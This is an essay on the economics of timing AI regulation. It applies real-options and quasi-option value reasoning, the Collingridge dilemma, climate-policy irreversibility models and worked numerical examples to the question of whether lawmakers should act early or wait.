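# When to Regulate AI: The Value of Waiting and the Cost of Uncertainty

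## Two decisions to wait: the lawmaker's and the firm's

Governments that want to limit the risks of a new technology have to choose when to act as well as what to require. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties. Governments can impose one early, when few people use the technology and its effects are still uncertain, or late, when the evidence is better and the technology has spread. Economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, mostly in investment, pollution and natural resources, and it is now part of most arguments about how to govern artificial intelligence.

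Lawmakers may delay a rule until they know more about the technology, and firms may delay investing until they know more about the rule. Waiting can help lawmakers write a better rule, but it also prolongs firms' uncertainty, and people may be harmed in the meantime.

Will Rinehart, an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, sets out both sides of this conflict in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). He wants legislators to slow down, although most people who raise the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology moves faster than law, want them to hurry. His reasoning comes from finance. A company with an uncertain project can invest now or decide later, and he argues that regulators can likewise act now or keep their authority in reserve. Acting now uses up flexibility that had some value, so an appraisal of a new rule has to count that loss alongside the rule's immediate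 benefits. He adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and similar documents already bear on it, as do consumer protection powers and a body of discrimination cases.

Rinehart concedes that for companies that deploy AI, the regulator's option to wait "shows up on their ledgers as regulatory uncertainty". He uses this to explain why Meta supports a federal law on children's apps, since one federal duty is easier to live with than many state bills and court cases. He still prefers waiting, because poorly drafted state laws, passed in a hurry to give firms certainty, could leave everyone worse off. That may well be right, but it depends on how the harm from such laws compares with the harm from uncertainty, and Rinehart doesn't put a figure on either.

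### What each side keeps open

In finance, a *real option* is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later, once better information is available. A state legislature has a real option if it leaves a bill on AI companions in committee this year and can still pass it next year. *Option value* is the gain from keeping a decision open until that information arrives. If the legislature learns during the year that its draft would have covered the wrong products, and corrects it, the value of waiting was in avoiding that mistake.

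Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, likened the firm's decision to a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. A firm that waits can invest if the project's prospects improve and walk away if they worsen. Pindyck argued that investing today gives up that choice and that the loss is a cost, so a project should be worth more than its price by some margin before a firm commits.

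*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, repeats a warning from the earlier literature that a postponed decision is an option in this sense only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on losses, and a real decision to make at the end. Lawmakers do not obviously meet these conditions. A legislature keeps its legal power to pass the bill next year, but it may lose the votes, and nothing caps the harm that occurs in the meantime. Other people also bear the losses when a legislature waits, whereas a firm bears most of the losses from its own delay. So Rinehart's analogy fits best where the harms are modest and lawmakers can still stop them later.

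Such losses are *interim harm*, meaning harm that a rule would have prevented and that occurs while lawmakers wait. The Take It Down Act, a US federal law, bans publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, but online platforms had a year to prepare for their duty to handle removal requests (National Law Review, *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect*, 2026). An image that stayed online during that year because platforms did not yet have to remove it is an example of interim harm. How much such harm occurred is unclear. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe AI-made intimate imagery, scams and fraud as well documented but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

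*Irreversibility* is how hard it is to undo a harm, an investment or a rule. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers a trained AI system runs on, it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual misusers but not determined ones.

Advocates of waiting reply that rules, too, are hard to undo. An essay in Lawfare calls premature regulation more damaging than prolonged study for this reason, and criticises bills in California and New York that used the computing power behind a model as a proxy for its danger. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, which urges US agencies to apply option analysis to rulemaking, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 67.4% of US regulations have never changed. But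 some of those rules may have stayed the same because nobody needed to amend them. Legislatures also sometimes reverse themselves quickly, as Colorado did when it repealed its AI Act in May 2026, before the act had taken effect. The Center for Growth and Opportunity grants that option value does not always favour delay, since a rule's expected benefits may exceed those of waiting.

For the firm, the money at stake is a *sunk cost*, spending that it cannot recover if the decision proves wrong. Pindyck's example is a steel plant, which can only make steel and so has little resale value when demand for steel falls. An example in AI is an employer that paid for impact assessments to meet Colorado's original act, which was due to start on June 30, 2026. *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*, a note from the law firm Proskauer, advised such employers to shift their planning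 to the narrower law that replaced it. The employer cannot recover what it spent on any earlier work that has no use under the new law.

*Regulatory uncertainty* is firms' doubt about whether, when or in what form a rule will apply to them. For example, a maker of résumé-screening software may not know whether a pending bill would class its product as "high-risk". Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, reviewed the research and found that regulation itself has mixed effects on innovation, while uncertainty consistently discourages it, especially among smaller firms. They worry about a federal executive order from the fall of 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, because attempts to remove rules can also create uncertainty.

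Their remedy, stable national law, is closer to Rinehart's position than it first appears, because both attribute the cost to unclear rules. They disagree, in effect, about whether legislatures already know enough about AI to write clear ones.

Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest at once to keep a rival out of a market, and that the less it can delay, the less its option to wait affects the decision. AI developers compete hard to be first, so an unsettled rule may not stop them from investing.

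### The Collingridge dilemma

Rinehart's argument assumes that a lawmaker who waits can still act effectively later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic reason to doubt this in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he argued, society can control it but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

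His example, retold by Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of automobiles, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harms are easy to see, but change is hard, partly because altering one established technology means altering the others that depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses a political reason, which is that groups gather around a technology and have an interest in keeping it going.

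The lawmaker's option to regulate is like a share option whose exercise price rises over time. Such an option is worth less than one with a fixed price, and its holder has reason to use it sooner. Collingridge's dilemma therefore does not refute Rinehart's advice to wait, but it limits how long that advice holds.

Bengio and colleagues restate the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, says the same uncertainty creates a strong temptation to delay regulation, and warns that serious harms could emerge before any protection exists.

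Taken literally, the dilemma would make control impossible at any time, and experience contradicts that. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites four decades of success against pollution and the safety record of civil aviation. It explains the success against pollution by noting that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Engineers may understand a new kind of factory poorly and still know exactly how its smoke behaves. Croy makes the related point that knowledge comes in degrees, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car.

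AI falls on both sides of this line. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that AI mostly accelerates activities that existing jurisdictions already cover. If a lender's model discriminates by race, for example, the wrong is familiar, and a legislator does not need years of study to understand it. But the *UCLA Law Review* article counts diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest risks to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description fairly well. The right time to introduce a rule may therefore differ from one AI harm to the next.

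Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are found quickly and cost little to fix. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct is itself costly, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution, let alone judged whether it was worth having.

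### Four situations that people call delay

A lawmaker's "delay" can mean at least four different things, and what a firm has to guess at changes with each.

Sometimes no legislature is planning a rule, so the firm has no draft to read and no date to wait for. Its uncertainty is then about existing law. *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* (Rinehart 2025) reports that the Massachusetts attorney general issued an advisory that existing consumer protection law applies to AI. A company there knows which statute applies but may not know how a court will apply it when a chatbot misleads a customer. It may also wonder whether an accident will change legislators' minds. On Pindyck's logic, this uncertainty is a fairly weak reason to postpone an investment, because another year of waiting may teach the firm nothing.

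A bill creates a sharper problem when its key terms still need defining. Virginia's House Bill 2094 depended on phrases such as "consequential decisions", "substantial factors" and "high-risk", which Rinehart expected courts would have to define. A firm facing such a bill is unsure whether the bill would cover its product and, if so, what compliance would cost. Amendments and a vote are still to come, so the firm has a good reason to wait for them. But passing the bill won't remove the uncertainty if legislators leave the definitions to the courts.

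Adopting a rule with a later start date removes most of that doubt. Platforms covered by the Take It Down Act could find out in advance what they had to do and by when. Enforcement began in May 2026, and the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warned of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. Before a rule takes effect, firms still don't know how strictly the agency will enforce it or whether the start date will change. Lawmakers in the EU and the United States have postponed AI rules, and each postponement puts the firms that prepared on time at a disadvantage.

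Finally, a rule may be on the books but under challenge in court, so a firm can't know whether it will survive. The firm's immediate risk of penalties then depends largely on whether the judge blocks enforcement during the case. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which generate realistic nude images of clothed people, took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the court refused to suspend the law while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contested it, largely because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. xAI appealed, so firms must obey the law knowing that a higher court may strike it down. In Colorado, McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* explains that a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement of the original AI Act on April 27, 2026, after xAI sued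 and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. Firms there had no immediate penalty to fear, but a later ruling could have revived the duty.

Colorado's replacement AI act combines several of these conditions. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026, with a start date of January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned that xAI's case might delay it. The attorney general must write detailed rules before the start date, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The pause on enforcement covers the new act too. As LawFuel describes it, the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI will file only once those rules are final. A company in Colorado thus had reason to be unsure what the law would require, when it would start and whether it would survive. Lawyers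 advised companies to prepare to comply with the statute's text and to assume that it would take effect in January.

How much a lawmaker gains from waiting also varies. A legislature that has drafted nothing can use whatever it learns, but one that has fixed the text and postponed the date must reopen the text to use new evidence. It may learn a lot about the constitution but very little about AI from a free-speech lawsuit like the one in Minnesota. Meanwhile, harm accumulates wherever the rule is not in force, whatever the reason. A particular delay is therefore worthwhile when the information gained improves the eventual rule enough to outweigh the interim harm plus the cost of the uncertainty.

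## Calculating what a delayed rule is worth

Economists first measured the gain from delay in decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should develop wilderness if development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the wilderness is worth. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Under the usual test, a project should go ahead if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Arrow, Fisher and Henry found that a planner who expects to learn more should require the benefits to exceed the costs by some margin, because developing now would prevent her from acting on what she learns.

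*Quasi-option value* is what a planner gains by putting off an irreversible decision until better information arrives. Arrow and Fisher added the "quasi" because environmental economists already used "option value" for a value that depended on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for a planner who cares only about the average outcome.

### Why a worthwhile project may be worth more later

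The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the crops would be worth, but it must wait one period to learn what the forest is worth. In the chapter's figures, a valuable forest yields 320 if the government keeps it and 140 if it clears it after waiting. An ordinary forest yields 60 if kept and 140 if cleared after waiting. A government that waits can choose the larger figure in either case.

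The ordinary calculation averages the forest's possible values and picks the action that best suits the average. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this method, which Fisher admits generations of analysts have used, himself included, understates the value of waiting. A planner who waits can choose after learning the payoffs, and the average payoff from choosing then is at least as large as the best average payoff from choosing now. For two actions with uncertain payoffs A and B, E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]), where E is the probability-weighted average. If nothing the planner might learn would change her choice, the two sides are equal and the information is worth nothing to her.

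Firms face the same problem. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), McDonald and Siegel modelled a firm that chooses when to pay for a project whose value and cost both fluctuate. They found that, under plausible assumptions, the firm should wait until the project is worth about twice what it costs. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* made this approach standard. Its simplest example is a factory whose product will rise or fall in price next year and then stay at that price. Fisher showed that this example has the same mathematical form as the wilderness problem.

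Delaying a safety rule leaves people exposed to harm in the meantime, whereas delaying the clearing of a forest leaves the forest standing. Delaying offshore drilling likewise protects the environment, as well as the public's money. In *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, Livermore argues that the US Interior Department sold leases too early because it treated drilling as now or never and ignored the option of drilling later. The OECD recognizes that delay can also do harm in climate policy, where it avoids spending that nobody could recover but may let irreversible warming continue. It wants analysts to count both effects.

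### A rule over two periods

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule for a new technology that has a 0.3 chance of being harmful. If the technology is harmful, the rule prevents harm worth 100 in each of two periods, and if it is harmless, the rule prevents nothing. The rule has a sunk cost of 50 for writing it and complying with it. Costs and benefits in the second period count for 0.9 of their face value.

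If the legislature acts now and the technology is harmful, the rule prevents harm worth 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. The expected value of acting now is 0.3 × 190 − 50 = 7, which is positive, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Now suppose the legislature waits, learns the truth at the start of the second period, and makes the rule only if the technology is harmful. The rule then prevents harm of 100 at a cost of 50, so the expected value of waiting is 0.3 × 0.9 × (100 − 50) = 13.5.

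| Decision | If harmful (chance 0.3) | If harmless (chance 0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the rule now | 190 − 50 = 140 | −50 | 7 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0.9 × (100 − 50) = 45 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Never make the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better by 6.5. The expected interim harm to the public is 30, from a 0.3 chance of losing 100. But waiting saves an expected 35, because there is a 0.7 chance that the legislature would have spent 50 on an unnecessary rule. It saves another 1.5 because, if the rule proves necessary, the legislature spends the 50 later, when it counts for less.

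The quasi-option value here is 6.5 on the OECD's definition, which compares waiting with the better of the two choices available today. The definition Fisher draws from the environmental literature measures what the information is worth to a legislature that has already decided not to act in the first period. That figure is 13.5, because a legislature that waited and learned nothing would make no rule, since the rule's expected benefit in the second period would be 30 and its cost 50. Fisher treated the environmental and financial definitions as equivalent, but the OECD cites later work by Traeger showing that they differ. For a legislature deciding whether to wait, 6.5 is the relevant number.

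The rule in this example has expected benefits of 57, but acting now beats waiting only if the rule costs less than about 41. Its expected benefits would therefore have to exceed its costs by nearly 40 percent.

The chance of harm matters just as much. *The Precautionary Principle when Project Implementation Capacity is Congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2022) considers a land-use version of the problem and divides the possible probabilities into ranges that call for different decisions. When the same method is applied to the rule, the rule fails the ordinary test if the chance of harm is below about 26 percent, and the legislature should act at once if it is above about 34 percent. The two methods disagree about what to do today only between those figures, where the ordinary test favours acting now but waiting would be better. Rinehart is right that regulators should count option value, but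 in this example it would rarely change their decision.

### What makes waiting a mistake

The example favors delay by assuming that a late rule stops all of the second period's harm, that the truth always becomes known, that lawmakers can always act on it, and that nobody else loses anything while they wait.

Some harm continues after a rule arrives, as when people keep sharing copies of a fake image. If a fraction *s* of the second-period harm persists despite a late rule, the value of waiting is 0.3 × 0.9 × (100 × (1 − *s*) − 50), or 13.5 − 27*s*. That falls to 7, the value of acting now, when *s* is about 0.24. If a larger fraction persists, the legislature should act now, even though it is certain to learn the truth by waiting. If half persists, a late rule has no net benefit.

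The evidence may also never arrive, or arrive too late for lawmakers to use. Waiting then helps only if they learn the truth and can still act, so its value is 13.5 multiplied by the chance of both. The break-even chance is 7 ÷ 13.5, or about 52 percent. If clear evidence has an 80 percent chance of arriving and a bill then has a 60 percent chance of passing, the chance of both is 48 percent. That is below the break-even point, so the legislature should act now.

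Finally, regulatory uncertainty can impose losses on firms and the public while lawmakers wait. If those losses exceed 6.5, acting now is better. That is only 13 percent of the cost of the rule, so even fairly small losses can make waiting the worse choice.

Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, describe a less obvious loss of this kind. In their model, a crisis may strike before a rule takes effect, and citizens can take precautions that make the rule work better. The later the rule is due, the less people invest in those precautions. For instance, banks that expect a rescue only after a crash have little reason to keep lending in the meantime. So the best date for the rule is earlier than it would be if citizens' behaviour didn't depend on the date.

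Changing one assumption at a time makes delay look safer than it is. Suppose that 10 percent of the harm persists, the combined chance of learning and acting is 80 percent, and the cost of uncertainty is 2. None of these changes comes near its break-even point alone, but together they reduce the value of waiting to 0.8 × (13.5 − 2.7) − 2, or about 6.6, which is slightly less than the value of acting now.

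### Conditions for delay in lawmaking

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) applies the economics of investment to legislation. According to Fagan and Khan's summary, lawmakers in the model should delay to the extent that the cost of making the law is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of having the rule is rising over time, and the rule's immediate benefits are small.

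The two-period example assumes sunk costs and growing certainty, but it can test the other conditions. The case for waiting depends heavily on the early benefits being small. If the harm in the first period were valued at more than about 122 instead of 100, the legislature should act now.

If the harm in the second period doubles to 200, the value of acting now and the value of waiting both go up by 27, because the legislature has the rule in place by then either way. So an advocate of delay has to show that the technology does little harm today, not just that it will matter more in five years.

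Parisi, Fon and Ghei also extended their model to cases where lawmakers learn from a law once it is in force. This favours acting earlier, because a legislature that waits misses those lessons.

How lawmakers write a rule affects how long they should wait to enact it. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2009) compares specific rules, which give more guidance, with general standards, which cover more situations, and concludes that the less precise a law is, the shorter the delay should be. In a 2006 working paper, Obidzinski and Deffains describe this as a choice between waiting and writing a less precise law. In a fast-changing field, a precise rule soon becomes obsolete, so lawmakers gain more by waiting to get it right. For example, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power may cover the wrong models within a few years.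 A duty to take reasonable care stays useful longer, because courts can apply it to products that nobody had thought of when lawmakers enacted it.

In the example, a flexible law makes part of the 50 recoverable. If the legislature acts now and the technology proves harmless, courts can read the law as requiring very little, so firms get back or avoid part of the cost. Acting now is better than waiting if that part is more than about 21 percent of the 50.

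However, a firm subject to a duty of reasonable care may not find out what the duty requires until a court decides a case, as Rinehart feared with Virginia's bill. A vague law passed early can therefore leave firms about as uncertain as a precise law passed late. Obidzinski and Deffains's result supports enacting a general standard early only where firms can work out roughly what it requires, perhaps because existing negligence law already covers similar conduct.

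### An option that can lapse

A legislature that waits may lose the votes it needs, and lobbying is the most familiar reason. Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that members of the US Congress have reasons to pass too few laws to prevent future financial crises. Members care about the next election, while preventing a later harm usually imposes costs now. The industries that would bear those costs organise against the bill, and opponents can cite uncertainty about the harm.

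That last point can also support waiting, because good evidence would remove the argument. *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* (Awad, 2022) gives a reason not to treat every request for delay as obstruction. In its model, lobbyists who want impatient legislators to postpone a vote have to promise sufficiently precise information later. Legislators could reasonably ask a company that wants more time what evidence it will produce and by when.

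Information can make agreement harder. Ginzburg (2024), in *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance*, models a committee whose two factions must both approve a project. Both will pay for it, but only one will benefit. While neither knows which, both may vote for it as a reasonable gamble. Once they find out, the losing faction blocks the project permanently. Ginzburg finds that such committees often wait too long and that a deadline often helps.

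An AI liability bill, for example, might end up favouring either the large developers or the companies that build on their models. Allies of both groups might support it until a study shows which group benefits. The chance of acting then depends on whether legislators learn this, so the figure to compare with 52 percent is the chance of passing the bill after the news, which may be lower than the chance of passing it today. News that a technology is dangerous may instead increase support for a bill. Ginzburg's result applies most directly to information about who gains and who loses.

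Voting also means that an option to wait can hurt a society, though it can't hurt a single firm, which can always ignore the option and invest today. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) shows this with a model in which each voter knows whether a project would benefit him now but not whether it would benefit him later. Voters in the model tend to be too reluctant to start projects that would be good for the group on average. Society may do better if it must choose now or never, and if project costs are evenly spread, this is true even under the best voting rule. The model probably overstates the problem because it leaves out payments from winners to losers, which real legislatures can sometimes arrange.

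Lawmakers may also have too little time to revisit a rule they postpone. Heyes and Kapur study an organisation that can carry out only one project at a time. A postponed project has to compete with whatever comes along next, and the organisation may never return to it, even if it proves to be good. They conclude that deciding early has extra value because it leaves the organisation free for later projects, and that this value is larger when those projects are likely to be important. A legislature that expects a heavy agenda next year therefore has a reason to settle an AI bill now.

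Even if none of this stops the legislature, delay may make the rule more expensive, as Collingridge warned. In the example, waiting is worse than regulating immediately if the cost of the rule rises from 50 to more than about 74 by the second period.

### Putting numbers on AI rules

We can calculate the answer in the example because it assumes that the chance of harm is exactly 0.3 and the harm is exactly 100. Nobody has such figures for most AI risks. Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that proposed AI rules are poorly suited to standard cost-benefit analysis because their costs and benefits are very uncertain and some possible harms are close to existential.

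The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) estimated that its preferred option had a net present social value of minus £351.1 million and a net cost to business of £29.7 million a year. The negative total counts against regulating, but it may understate the benefits because compliance costs are usually much easier to price than harms that never happen. It also doesn't show whether the same rules would be worth more if introduced two years later.

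Gibson and Tang discuss break-even analysis as one alternative, in which an analyst who doesn't know a quantity works out how large it would have to be to reverse the decision. Legislators can't know that 24 percent of a harm will persist, but they may be able to tell whether the share is nearer a tenth or a half. Gibson and Tang also recommend treating a set of AI rules as an investment with built-in options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. That requires a government to keep monitoring the technology and be willing to reopen its decisions.

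US officials have been more cautious about option analysis than the Center for Growth and Opportunity. In 2023 draft guidance on regulatory analysis, the White House suggested using option analysis in "some situations", such as rules on exhaustible resources or endangered species, and warned that delay may be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm.

The little evidence on how large option values are in practice comes from environmental studies. The OECD describes research by Bulte and colleagues on forests in Costa Rica, where uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but ordinary valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world, mattered considerably more. In a survey of only 158 respondents about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found that the chance to spend another year learning accounted for more than 75 percent of what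 people would pay. The Costa Rican result seems the better guide for AI, because this section's example is just as sensitive to ordinary valuation. If analysts put the harm at 100 a period when it is really 122, they will recommend waiting even though it is no longer the better choice.

The OECD points out that when the probabilities are unknown, waiting may reveal them too, so the method can still apply. If waiting would not reduce the ignorance, there is nothing to gain from delay.

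Gibson and Tang think that the possibility of near-existential harm should lead policymakers to err on the side of caution. The arithmetic supports them only if a late rule would fail to stop most of the harm. Suppose the chance of harm is 3 percent instead of 30 and the harm is 1,000 a period instead of 100. Acting now is still worth 7. Waiting is now worth 0.03 × 0.9 × (1,000 − 50), or about 25.7, nearly twice as much as before, because the rule is even more likely to prove unnecessary. For a legislature that cares only about averages, a rare and severe risk is therefore a stronger reason to wait than a common and moderate one, provided that a late rule can still stop the harm. If more than about 69 percent of the harm would persist, acting now is better. That would be true of human extinction, but not of a severe fault that engineers could repair within weeks.

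## When harm cannot be undone

Although sunk costs are a reason to wait, permanent harm is a reason to act early. Economists have compared the two effects mostly in work on climate change, where both can be large.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of a coal-burning power company that has to install scrubbers to clean its exhaust. The scrubbers are a sunk cost, but greenhouse gases emitted while the government waits may stay in the air for a very long time. Pindyck calls avoiding this lasting damage a "sunk benefit" of acting now. Analysts will favour rules too readily if they ignore sunk costs and reject them too readily if they ignore sunk benefits, so a government cannot decide when to act from irreversibility alone.

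### Which side the climate models favour

In Pindyck's model, a pollutant builds up as firms emit it and slowly decays. Every ton does damage each year it remains. The damage per ton rises and falls at random, so the government knows its current value but can't be sure of its future value. At any time, the government can pay a sunk cost to end emissions permanently.

In his main example, firms emit 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, ending these emissions costs $2 billion, the interest rate is 4 percent, and 2 percent of the pollutant decays each year. If the annual damage per ton is certain to stay constant, the government should act once it reaches $16. If the damage fluctuates by about 20 percent a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32. At $20, acting now would prevent $2.5 billion of damage at a cost of $2 billion, for a net gain of $0.5 billion. But the option to act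 later is worth $0.78 billion, so waiting is better.

If the pollutant is permanent, both thresholds fall by a third, to about $10.70 without uncertainty and $21.30 with it. The government should act earlier because each ton does harm for longer. But uncertainty still doubles the threshold, so at $20 the government should still wait. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already captures the effect of permanence here, if analysts count all the years of damage.

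In Pindyck's model, more uncertainty always means more delay, because adopting the policy commits society to cutting emissions in every future year, while waiting a month adds only a month's pollution. He acknowledges that treating the whole cost as sunk may be extreme, and for many AI rules it probably is. If a firm pays auditors every year and the legislature can repeal the rule, as Colorado's did, only the money already spent is sunk, which weakens the case for delay.

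Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the same conflict as a choice between emitting too little today and investing too little in pollution control. According to Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, Kolstad's simulations favoured waiting, because sunk investment justified spending less on cutting emissions while the permanence of the gases did not justify spending more.

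Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) suggest in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* why permanence may matter so little. They argue that it restricts a society's later choices only if bad news would make people want to take gas out of the air, which they consider unlikely. If people would only want to emit less than before, they can still do so, and the later cuts make up for higher emissions now. A harm can therefore last for centuries without limiting what a government can usefully do after it learns more.

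Contrary to Kolstad, Narain and Fisher found that the accumulation of gases has a stronger effect than sunk investment. They attribute the difference partly to how each model defines irreversibility and partly to how it treats catastrophe. In the earlier theoretical work, people's actions could not change the chance of a catastrophe. In Narain and Fisher's model, more gas in the air makes one more likely, which strengthens the case for early cuts and weakens the case for holding back investment. Pindyck objects that a catastrophe of this kind has very little effect on timing, since it only makes people discount the future more heavily. That is correct if the risk is fixed, but if emissions raise the risk, cutting them also makes the catastrophe less likely.

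The kind of uncertainty also affects how long to wait. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous, 2023) extends Pindyck's model to a government that doesn't know whether the damage per ton is trending up or down. Larger random fluctuations still delay action, but a steeper possible trend brings it forward on average. A legislature therefore has less reason to wait if it is unsure whether AI scams are multiplying or dying out than if it is unsure only how many there will be next year.

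Gollier and colleagues also ask whether governments should act earlier because they expect to learn more, and the answer depends on people's attitudes to risk. They compare two societies that face the same risk from consuming a possibly toxic product, but only one expects scientists to learn more about that risk. That society can adjust later, so it has less need to cut back now. But its later consumption will depend on what scientists learn, so it also has a riskier future to prepare for.

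Which effect is stronger depends on the utility function *v*, which measures how much people value consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike risk. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly they save when their future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues found that expected learning justifies earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In the most common family of utility functions, risk aversion is *a*/*c* and prudence is (*a* + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption and *a* is a constant, so the condition requires *a* to be less than 1. With logarithmic utility, a standard textbook choice, *a* is 1 and expected learning makes no difference.

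They call these conditions restrictive but plausible. The comparison is basically the same whether or not the harm is irreversible. Their results give only limited support to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Gollier and Treich also concluded that the advice to keep more options open when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis", because other effects intervene.

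### A new technology that may turn out to be dangerous

Climate models concern a known pollutant. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) instead model technologies like generative AI, which may prove harmful in many uses at once. They ask how quickly society should adopt such a technology while it is still learning whether the technology is harmful.

The model economy has many sectors, like schools, banks and hospitals. Each sector uses either an old, safe technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have many harmful uses. After a disaster, every sector still using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but some can't.

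Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so each year without one makes people more confident that none is coming. Under Bayes' rule, the probability μ that a disaster lies ahead falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) a year. In the main example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8 percent.

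A planner who wants the best average outcome for society should let a sector adopt the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates gₙ and gₒ, and α measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. On the right, μλ is the chance of a disaster, as a yearly rate, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The brackets contain the losses of a sector that can't switch back: it gives up the old technology's output and suffers damage of δ for every α that the new one produces. Dividing by ρ − gₒ or ρ − gₙ adds up these losses as they grow over time, discounted at the rate ρ. A sector should adopt when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

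Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4 percent and an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year. The new technology starts out equal to the old one and improves by either 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year. They assume that half of the sectors using it could not switch back after a disaster, but cite no evidence for that figure. The damage ranges from one to five times output. They set the chance of disaster at 20 percent, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

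In a sector where the damage would be three times output, the slower-improving new technology would produce 13% more than the old one after 20 years without a disaster. The expected loss is 44% of the old technology's output, so the sector should wait. After 40 years without a disaster, the gain is 27% and the expected loss has fallen to 19%, so the sector should adopt. Sectors with less potential damage should adopt sooner. Applying the condition to every sector gives the following paths.

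| Years without a disaster | Chance that one lies ahead | Sectors that should have adopted, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have adopted, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption should be gradual so that fewer sectors are stuck with AI if a disaster happens. It should start slowly and speed up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

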